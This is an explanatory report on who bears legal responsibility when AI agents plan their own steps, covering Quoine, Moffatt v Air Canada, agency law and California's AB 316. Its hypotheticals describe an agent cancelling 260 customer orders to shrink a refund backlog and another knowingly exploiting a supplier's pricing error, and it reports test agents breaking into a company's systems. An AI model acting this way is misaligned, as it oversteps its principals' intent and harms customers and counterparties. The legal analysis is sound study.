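# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Makes Its Own Plan

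## What people decide and what the agent decides

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal from a person and then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. Those steps are its plan. If someone asks it to book a trip, write working code or tidy an inbox, the agent decides which websites to open, which files to change and which messages to send. Sometimes a step does harm or commits someone to a deal they never wanted. Responsibility may then fall on the person who set the goal, the organisation that put the agent to work (the deployer), the company that trained the model or built the agent (the developer), or perhaps nobody.

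Few legislatures have written rules for AI agents that make their own plans, so courts mostly have to use rules developed for employees, defective goods and careless professionals. Many of those rules assume that a person had the harmful act in mind, or could have. That assumption is often false when an AI agent acts. This is already a practical problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The word "agent" can also cause confusion, because lawyers have long used it for a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal. This report uses "legal agent" for that older meaning.

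### How a goal becomes a plan

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input. Suppose a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might notice that it doesn't know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The user never mentioned a policy, and Claude added this step to its plan only because an earlier one failed.

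*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares ordinary software, whose responses a programmer specifies in advance, to a vending machine that dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter that learns from examples is already different, since it develops its own rules for sorting mail. An agent differs even more, because it makes a chain of choices and each one changes the situation for the next. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) adds that chance enters at every step, so tiny differences at the start can grow into very different plans.

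Goals also leave things out. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that anticipating every scenario in an instruction would be impractical, which is also true of instructions to people. The agent fills the gaps, sometimes badly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, warns that an agent's plan can contradict what the user wanted or drift from an earlier plan because the model makes something up or misreads the request. One mistake can then lead to another, as when an invented inventory figure causes an agent to reorder far too much.

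A harmful step may not appear in the user's instructions, because the user gave only a goal, or in the code, because the developer trained the model's behaviour rather than writing it out. It's also possible that no one ever considered the step, because the agent made its plan during the run, in response to facts that no person had looked at.

### The refund backlog

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen equipment has 400 open refund requests. On Tuesday the customer service manager tells the shop's AI agent to clear the refund backlog by Friday. Many of the requests concern one item, such as a cracked bowl, in a larger order, and the rest of the order hasn't left the warehouse yet. Checking these claims is slow because it requires looking at photos and writing to the warehouse. The agent finds that if it cancels a whole order, the shop's software refunds the customer and closes the request.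 By Thursday night it has cancelled 260 orders. The backlog is much smaller, but many customers, including a caterer with a wedding on Saturday, will not get the pans they were waiting for.

Nobody told the agent to cancel anything. Still, people made a good many decisions on the way there:

- Staff at the model's developer chose how to train it, including how readily it stops to ask when an instruction is unclear.
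- Engineers at a software company built the refund agent on top of that model. They made it ask for confirmation before any payment above a set amount, and they didn't think of cancellations.
- The shop's owner bought the product and chose to run it without a person approving each action.
- The IT administrator gave the agent its credentials. It got an ordinary staff login, which carries the right to cancel orders as well as to refund them.
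- The manager set the goal and the deadline, and said nothing about method.
- An assistant had the job of watching the agent's activity on top of her usual work. She saw the number of open requests falling and took it for good news.
- The manager and the administrator could both have stopped the agent. The manager didn't look until Friday, and nobody had asked the administrator to look at all.

The manager let the agent choose its own steps, and the administrator decided what its tools and permissions allowed it to do. IMDA distinguishes these as the agent's autonomy and its action-space. The agent needed both to make the cancellations, so a narrower login would have prevented them whatever the model planned. This is why IMDA's framework recommends giving an agent the fewest permissions it can work with and requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions.

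Training also matters, though less directly. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The company found that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. A choice the developer's staff made months earlier may therefore determine whether the agent asks the manager, "May I cancel these?" Designing safeguards also involves deciding when the agent should ask. Anthropic's coding product has a mode that shows the user the whole plan before anything happens, so the user can edit or approve it. If the manager had approved a plan that included "cancel the order", a person would have had that step in mind, and the case would look much more familiar.

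It would be easy to blame the assistant too much. Someone else decided to make watching the agent a side job for her. People who supervise a reliable system also come to trust it too much, and people who get constant requests for approval stop reading them. IMDA suggests that organisations measure this, for instance by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, since a very low rate may mean that they are approving everything without checking.

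### The routes by which law could reach someone

A customer who wants compensation, or a prosecutor who wants a conviction, has several bodies of law to try.

The caterer's easiest claim is probably in contract. Attribution is a legal rule that treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company, and in contract it determines whose offer, acceptance or cancellation a message was. The caterer has to show that the agent's messages count as the shop's own, for example because the shop put the agent to work on its order system, and that the shop failed to deliver what it had promised. In common-law countries, a seller that doesn't deliver has generally broken the contract even if nobody was careless, unless the terms let it cancel. The lack of a human plan therefore does little to weaken this claim, but it is a bigger problem for the caterer where a rule of contract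 depends on what a party knew or meant, since nobody at the shop had thought about that order.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer pays for an employee's, even if the party paying was not at fault. The claimant must prove the relationship, the wrong, and a close enough link between the wrong and the job. An AI agent does not fit easily into the employee's role. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by a group of lawyers on harms that nobody caused deliberately, takes the view that an AI has no legal personhood. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that an AI therefore cannot itself be liable. This means the agent commits no legal wrong for which the shop, as employer, could be vicariously liable. The shop could still be vicariously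 liable for its human staff if one of them was careless.

That leads to negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom one owed it. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects negligence to remain the main route for claims over harms from AI where no contract covers the matter. Gabison and Xian note that in the United States a principal can be negligent in choosing whom to rely on and in supervising them. Both ideas carry over fairly naturally to the shop's owner and to whoever arranged the monitoring. Causation is the hardest part of such a claim, because a defendant might argue that the agent's unpredicted output broke the chain between the careless act and the harm. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, considers this argument, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes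 discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. Foreseeability is also a problem, especially in claims against whoever trained the model. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. The caterer has also lost only money, a kind of loss that courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to compensate in negligence.

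Product liability focuses on the product rather than on people's conduct. A maker or seller is liable for harm that a defective product causes, and Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States the defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. The claimant has to identify the defect and show that it caused the harm. That is hard when no line of code is faulty and the same agent, given the same instruction, might have handled the refunds properly on another day. Herbosch accepts that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects fits AI poorly, and suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Some claims fail before the question of a defect arises. According to the Law Gazette, a speaker on the taskforce's statement noted that the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act, which makes producers strictly liable, doesn't apply to pure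 software.

Strict liability, the wider category, is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. It includes much of product liability and the liability of people who keep dangerous animals. The claimant still has to show that a strict liability rule covers the activity or thing and that it caused the damage. An unwritten plan matters least under strict liability, because nobody has to explain what a reasonable person would have foreseen or prevented. The caterer's difficulty is finding a rule that covers refund-handling software.

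Most serious crimes, and some civil claims, have an intent requirement, which means proving that a particular defendant had a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Nobody at the shop intended the cancellations or knew of them while they were happening. Recklessness, roughly defined as consciously taking an unjustified risk, comes closest. It might apply to a manager who had seen the agent cancel orders the month before and ran it again anyway. Without some history of that kind, the prosecutor has only the agent's behaviour, which doesn't establish any defendant's state of mind.

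### The responsibility gap

These routes can all fail to identify anyone who is liable. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap", according to the law firm Wiggin. Philosophers had already been arguing for two decades about the moral version, a responsibility gap, in which someone suffers harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the classic argument that such gaps exist.

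The starting point is a principle about fairness. A person is responsible for an action only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts, could freely decide, and had alternatives to choose from. Ordinary machines fit the principle well. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, the operating manual hands control to the operator, and the operator answers for the results as long as the machine keeps to the specification. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers. Matthias then argues that learning machines upset the arrangement:

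1. Programmers lose control over what they make. They can read and correct a conventional program line by line, but they can find out what a neural network will do only by testing it.
2. The machine's surroundings take over part of the shaping, as it picks up new behaviour from the people and situations it meets.
3. A machine that must cope with change has to learn while it works. It learns by trial and error, so some errors come with the method and no programmer could have removed them.
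4. Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, because the machine is faster than the supervisor or has better information.
5. Society can't do without such machines, since simpler ones cannot do the work.

If all this holds, some harmful acts will occur that nobody had enough control over to deserve blame. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. Blaming the manufacturer would be unjust because it could neither predict nor prevent that wait, but if nobody is blamed, the responsibility gap remains.

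Parts of Matthias's argument fit today's AI agents better than they fitted lifts. His claim about supervision still applies. IMDA insists that humans stay accountable, but concedes that continuous oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. His claim about learning on the job fits less closely, because a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it works. The text, memory and results it works from change instead, though its behaviour may be just as hard to predict. His claim that we can't do without the machine looks weakest, because he had planetary exploration and medical diagnosis in mind, whereas the kitchen shop could have hired two temporary staff.

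Matthias also acknowledges in a footnote that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but critics consider it central. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. Most people would hold the driver responsible despite the lack of control over the car, because the driver knew of the risk, was able to weigh it, and chose to drive. A person can therefore be responsible without controlling the final event, if they made an earlier decision when they knew, or ought to have known, what kind of thing could follow. The Law Gazette's speaker similarly observed that in legal practice there is nearly always someone who decided to deploy the AI.

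This seems to me the right place to look, but it has a limit that the chapter itself admits.

The chapter admits that this reply has a limit, since a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether they were foreseeable depends largely on how specifically they are described. Nobody at the shop could have foreseen that the agent would cancel 260 orders because cancelling happens to close a request. They could more plausibly have foreseen that an agent with a staff login and a deadline might do something drastic to customers' orders, and by 2026 official guidance was listing risks of roughly that kind. But if the description is broad enough, everything is foreseeable. Anyone who uses an agent knows that something may go wrong, so foreseeability in that broad sense doesn't help identify who was at fault.

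*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also distinguishes a true gap from the "problem of many hands", where several people are responsible and it is hard to say how much each is responsible for. Its example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after a crew member left the doors open and nobody checked them. The kitchen shop case looks rather similar, because it involved a series of ordinary decisions, several of them a bit careless.

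### Fluid agency

Mukherjee and Chang doubt that the law can rely so heavily on foresight. They describe the behaviour of modern agents as stochastic (chance affects each step), dynamic (it responds to everything earlier in the exchange) and adaptive (it picks up a user's preferences without anyone stating them), and call this combination "fluid agency". They argue that the law of civil wrongs has relied on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. Courts can cope as long as one of these is present. Someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results has control, and the maker of a narrow diagnostic tool can foresee much of what may go wrong with it. Fluid agency weakens both, as in the case of the shop, where the manager chose none of the steps and the model's developer had never heard of the business.

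Mukherjee and Chang expect blame to be misplaced as a result. It may fall on the nearest human, who had little real control, which the researcher Madeleine Elish called the "moral crumple zone". The shop's assistant could easily be blamed this way. Or a company may profit from an agent and escape liability for it, because vicarious liability requires an employee or a legal agent and the software is neither. Mukherjee and Chang would place liability on whoever controlled design and deployment beforehand, rather than try to trace where the harmful step originated. Liability would be strict in high-stakes fields, with some relief for those who tested and monitored properly.

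The argument is strongest about where the idea of cancelling came from, which may be impossible to trace. But the staff login and the decision to do without approvals can both be traced. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that American anti-discrimination law already holds employers responsible for biased hiring software, even when a vendor built it, so whether the company escapes responsibility depends a good deal on which law applies.

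Others accept much the same facts but worry less. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the UK taskforce's draft defined AI by its unpredictable output, its opaque reasoning and the user's limited control. Legal IT Insider reports that the taskforce still concluded that English law can resolve most disputes without new legislation. Herbosch wants to refine existing law rather than overhaul it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that hasty statutes are the greater danger. Much of the disagreement is about whether a court has to explain the agent's step or need only judge the human decisions around it. The Law Gazette's speaker thought the gap in proving causation was more theoretical than real, but allowed that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases".

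## Bargains and promises made by software: Quoine and Air Canada

Before AI agents came into wide use, courts were already dealing with bargains that no human had seen. The fullest ruling is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerns 13 cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made in April 2017 at about 250 times the market price.

### Thirteen trades

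Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. Its Quoter Program read prices from other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders, so customers always had someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, did the same on a smaller scale, with software that needed hardly any human attention. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed nearly all of the software.

Boonen's program worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He realised that there might sometimes be too few orders to work from, and that the program would then stall. So he gave it a fallback, a "deep price" at which it would offer one ether for 10 bitcoin. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. Then several things went wrong in a row:

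1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the Quoter Program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down until hardly any were left.
3. The exchange's software used those orders to judge whether customers could repay their loans. It now calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.
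4. B2C2's program, which no longer had enough orders to work from, had switched to the deep price. Its offers became the cheapest on the exchange, which matched them with the two customers' orders.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and the court found no other term that allowed it to cancel. Quoine therefore had to argue that the two customers' mistake had made the trades invalid from the start.

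### Whose knowledge counts

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew it. Equity, the branch of law that judges developed to soften strict legal rules, also lets a court set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew or should have known, and nobody there knew about the trades until the next morning.

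Four of the five judges dealt with this by looking at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen had set the deep price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the appeal judges agreed.

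WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that the trial judge considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program, while the appeal court extended the period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone could learn while the program was running that other traders were making a mistake, leave it running to take advantage of them, and rely on not having known when they wrote it. But Quoine had no evidence that anyone at B2C2 had noticed Quoine's troubles before the trades.

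The majority also had a simpler reason for rejecting the defence at common law. In its view, the two customers had made no mistake about the price, because the programs had set it as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down, and a mistake about the surrounding circumstances doesn't make a contract void. The trades were valid, so Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

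Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen long before the trades happened, and would instead have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them and the state of the market. Boonen's own reaction was good evidence of this, because at 6.15 the next morning he had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody suggested that reversing the trades would upset any rights a third party had acquired. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a human checking each deal, and that a court shouldn't add such a check afterwards.

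Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But it makes automated trades less certain, because a party can't be sure of a surprising bargain until someone has considered how it came about.

### When no programmer had the bargain in mind

The majority's rule applied to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

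Suppose the kitchen shop lets an AI agent buy its stock. A supplier's website mistakenly offers a £390 mixer for £39, and the agent orders 50. The agent writes in its log that the price is probably an error and that it should order before the supplier corrects it. Working backwards from this order doesn't lead to anyone with the relevant knowledge. The developer's staff had never heard of the supplier when they trained the model. The engineers who built the purchasing tool told it to look for good value, and the manager asked for mixers. Given the same request on another day, the agent might have emailed the supplier to check the price.

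If a human buyer had written that line, the supplier could escape the contract. Here no person at the shop knew of the mistake, so the shop might keep its cheap mixers. Low and Mik, two academic critics whom the court quoted, had raised a similar worry about simple programs. They pointed out that someone who trades by algorithm never knows about the individual deal, and so might never be held responsible for exploiting a mistake.

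The majority answered that a programmer needn't have foreseen the exact mistake, only the type. That helps with some AI agents, since engineers who tell an agent to search for pricing errors certainly have the type in mind. The court was also willing to consider the knowledge of whoever was running the program, which would include a manager who reads the log on Monday and lets the agent keep ordering on Tuesday. But if nobody gave such an instruction or read the log, no one has the knowledge that the majority's rule requires. A court could treat the log itself as the shop's knowledge, but that would go considerably beyond *Quoine*. Mance's question is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on who composed the plan. Any reasonable buyer who saw a £390 mixer for £39 would at least suspect a mistake.

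### The airline's chatbot

Both sides in *Quoine* used software. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, began when a person believed what a company's software had told them.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline wouldn't refund the difference.

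Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another.

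Rivers decided the claim on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of these and awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

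So the tribunal compensated Moffatt for Air Canada's carelessness rather than enforcing the chatbot's answer as a term of the contract. The difference could matter in a harder case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Another company might produce months of test results and argue that it had been careful. That would be a serious defence to a negligence claim, but it wouldn't help much if the customer could show that the chatbot's words were the company's own promise.

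### What a legal agent can commit its principal to

Air Canada's argument would have been odd even if a human employee had given the wrong answer, because the law has long held businesses to what their representatives agree to on their behalf. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others and prevents them from escaping the consequences of that choice.

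The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that isn't itself a statute but that courts often follow. Under its definition, the principal and the legal agent must both agree to the arrangement, and the principal must have control. The legal agent can then make contracts that bind the principal. (Different rules cover wrongs done to strangers.)

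A legal agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it, even if the principal never mentioned that particular step. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. Because the matter was urgent and the boss gave no other instructions, the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, but not to book a private jet.

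Under apparent authority, a purchase binds a shop if the seller reasonably believes that the buyer is allowed to buy for the shop, and that belief can be traced to something the shop said or did. This holds even if the shop had privately forbidden the purchase. The rule protects people who can't see a company's internal instructions. Desai and Riedl note that without it, principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, and nobody would want to deal with a legal agent.

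A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this binds the principal as if the legal agent had acted with actual authority. The US federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit has a model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, which requires the principal to make a conscious decision with full knowledge of the relevant events. A principal also can't accept the benefits of a transaction and reject the rest, according to the California authorities in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*.

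In return, a legal agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within their actual authority, obey lawful instructions, and work with reasonable care and skill. They mustn't take secret benefits from the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for themselves. A legal agent who breaks these duties may have to compensate the principal. They can recover their costs from the principal if they keep to their authority.

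### Why a program is only an instrument

The American Law Institute takes the view that a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, even though an AI agent that buys things for a user looks a lot like a legal agent. Principals and agents must both be persons, which here means they can hold rights and owe duties. A company qualifies, but a dog or a program doesn't. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes a passage that calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011), a textbook, states the same rule and adds that it holds even when the machine serves as an intermediary.

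The rule may not be permanent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that the Restatement's commentary describes programs as instruments "at present", and argues that its drafters had simple automated tools in mind. He would recognise systems that can handle unforeseen situations as persons for the purposes of agency law. But personhood wouldn't give an AI agent any money to pay damages. Desai and Riedl fear that it would also come with liability shields and make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility, as Air Canada tried to do.

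Outside contract law, US courts have started to treat AI agents as their users' tools in cases about computer trespass. Wu reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a shopping assistant from the AI company Perplexity that operated on Amazon's website. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Their conclusion depended on the assistant running in a browser on the user's own machine. The court did not decide what would happen if an agent ran on its provider's servers, as many now do.

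### A purchase the user never wanted

Suppose the kitchen shop's manager tells the AI agent to restock mixing bowls for Christmas. The shop normally buys 60 steel ones. The agent orders 2,000 copper bowls from the usual wholesaler.

If a human buyer had placed this order, they would have had no actual authority, since they couldn't reasonably have believed that the manager wanted 2,000 copper bowls. The shop might still have to pay if it had let the buyer place earlier orders and the wholesaler saw nothing strange in this one. The shop could then claim its loss from the buyer. But if the wholesaler's sales representative knew the shop and could see that the order made no sense, the buyer would have had no apparent authority either, and the shop could refuse the bowls.

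The shop is in a weaker position with an AI agent. Under the instrument rule, the order is the shop's own, sent with its own tool, and it's hard to argue that a tool exceeded its authority. The shop has no disloyal or careless buyer to sue, though it may have a claim against the company that supplied the software. *Quoine* doesn't help the shop much either. The majority would probably treat the manager's mistake like the two customers' mistake about the exchange, as one about how the software would behave rather than about the terms of the order.

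The sensible solution is to keep agency law's protection for innocent sellers, along with its limit. A wholesaler who had no reason to suspect an error could enforce the order, but one who realised that it must be an error could not. This rule is harder to apply if the wholesaler also uses software, because then nobody on that side believes anything about the order. A court could instead use Mance's test and ask whether a reasonable trader would have realised that the order was an error.

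The shop's later conduct also matters. Strictly speaking, ratification doesn't fit an instrument, because it means approving an act "done by another", a definition that the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes. But if the manager discovers the error, sells 300 of the bowls at a profit, and then tries to return the other 1,700, a court is unlikely to be sympathetic, whatever it calls the doctrine. It would be different if the bowls had sat unopened in the warehouse, because nobody would yet have made a decision about them.

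### What the statutes add

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. ("Electronic agent" is the Act's term for automated software and does not imply legal agency.) An individual can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button that they know will complete a purchase. The shop therefore can't get out of the order for 2,000 bowls merely because nobody looked at it.

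Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law and has no special rule for an order that the software's owner would never have wanted. Another section lets an individual undo a mistake, but only their own mistake in dealing with someone else's system, such as typing 200 instead of 20 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. In their official comments, the drafters expected software to stay within its preset programming, but they allowed that it might one day learn and devise its own instructions, something like today's AI agents, and they left it to the courts to adapt.

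The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, goes further. Like any model law, it has no force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action in the way the parties have agreed or, if they haven't agreed on anything, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It then makes an exception for unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions are met:

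- the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

This exception comes close to the sensible solution for the copper bowls. To escape the contract, the shop would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected such an order and that the wholesaler should have realised this. The exception also suits AI agents better than the majority's rule in *Quoine*, because it doesn't require anyone to find a programmer who had the bargain in mind.

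The wholesaler could still reply that anybody who gives an AI agent a company account with no spending limit should expect some strange orders. Whether a particular order should have been expected depends, like foreseeability in negligence, on how broadly one describes the event. A court would also have to decide when a party's knowledge counts. B2C2 had no idea anything was wrong when its program made the trades, but Boonen realised it within hours.

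### How far agency law can guide

Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are not legal agents, but they want designers to use agency law as a list of problems to solve, such as unclear authority, conflicts of interest, and third parties who don't know whom they are dealing with. Software can sometimes solve these better than threats of liability can. An AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller's systems accept its request, so sellers and users can build limits into the connection between them. For example, the wholesaler's system could refuse any order from the shop above £2,000 until the manager confirms it. This would stop the purchase and show the wholesaler how far the agent's authority went, which a human buyer might conceal. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest and to explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

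Such limits work only against problems that somebody has anticipated. The refund agent's engineers required confirmation for large payments, but the agent cancelled orders instead.

The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the comparison itself is misleading because agency law was made for self-interested people, who stay loyal partly to avoid losing money, work or their reputation. An AI agent has none of these to lose. It also answers to several parties, because the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product on it and the user all shape what it does. When their instructions conflict, the developer's usually override the user's, often for good safety reasons. An AI agent therefore can't owe the user the undivided loyalty that the law expects from a legal agent.

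This is a strong objection to giving AI agents duties, because duties make little sense without a person who can be held responsible for breaking them. It is a weaker objection to using the rules on authority. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the seller reasonably believed, and neither requires the intermediary to have a mind. Actual authority is harder to apply, because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed.

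That person may be the company providing the service. One example in the position paper is a fictitious literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. The agency is the author's legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent for a flight under $300, because the traveller is just a customer dealing with the airline. Even a company that does act for its users can often reduce its duties by contract, so its terms of service may cap its liability for an unwanted purchase or require the user to take the complaint to arbitration.

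## Vicarious liability and California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own mistakes. California has barred that sort of argument in civil cases since 1 January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The statute removes a defense but doesn't create a new reason to sue, so it doesn't help someone who can't prove that anyone was careless. Vicarious liability might help, because it makes employers pay for wrongs they didn't commit themselves, but judges developed it with human employees in mind.

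### What AB 316 takes away

The ban, as it appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* gives the law's broad definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. An AI agent certainly qualifies, and a spam filter that learns from examples probably does too. In the refund case, the ban would cover the model's developer, the engineers who built the refund agent on top of the model, and the shop.

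Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason for escaping liability that the defendant has to prove, and can present evidence about causation or foreseeability. They can also present evidence of someone else's comparative fault, which may let a court divide the loss among those to blame. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify these points, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

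The bill's author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), four lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, describe the statute as narrow in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* and point out that it doesn't create strict liability.

Suppose the caterer who lost her pans sues in California for negligence, naming both the shop and the software company that built the refund agent. AB 316 would affect their arguments like this:

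| What a defendant might argue | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to cancel the orders, so we aren't responsible. | Not allowed |
| We had tested the agent for six months and had no reason to expect cancellations. | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The pans were stuck in a port and would have missed the wedding anyway. | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| The shop gave the agent a full staff login, against our written advice. | Allowed, as evidence of the shop's comparative fault |

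The caterer still has to prove negligence, and the staff login and the lack of checks are decent evidence of it. But suppose the shop had tested the agent on 1,000 old requests and given it a login that could only issue refunds. Suppose also that the agent had cancelled the orders through a fault in the warehouse's software that nobody knew about. The shop couldn't blame the AI, but it could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

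Some arguments fall between those the statute bars and those it allows. The software company might argue that the agent's choice was so unpredictable that nobody could have guarded against it. The statute allows arguments about foreseeability, but the evidence for this one is the agent's autonomy. The most workable reading is that autonomy can't be a complete defense, but facts about how the agent behaved can help show what people could have foreseen. Lee and colleagues read the statute in much the same way.

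### How an employer comes to pay for an employee

Suppose now that a temporary worker called Dan had handled the backlog. To clear it faster, he emails 40 customers that the manufacturer has recalled their pans, which isn't true, and asks them to agree to a cancellation. The caterer agrees and has to hire pans at short notice. If she wants the shop to pay for Dan's lie, even though nobody else there knew about it, she must establish three things:

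1. **The relationship.** Dan has to be an employee or something close to one. Courts look mainly at whether the business controls how he does the work. A business isn't usually vicariously liable for an independent contractor, such as a courier firm.
2. **The wrong.** Dan must have committed a legal wrong himself. Here it is deceit, because he told the caterer something he knew to be false, meaning her to act on it, and she lost money by doing so.
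3. **The scope of employment.** The wrong must be closely enough connected with Dan's job.

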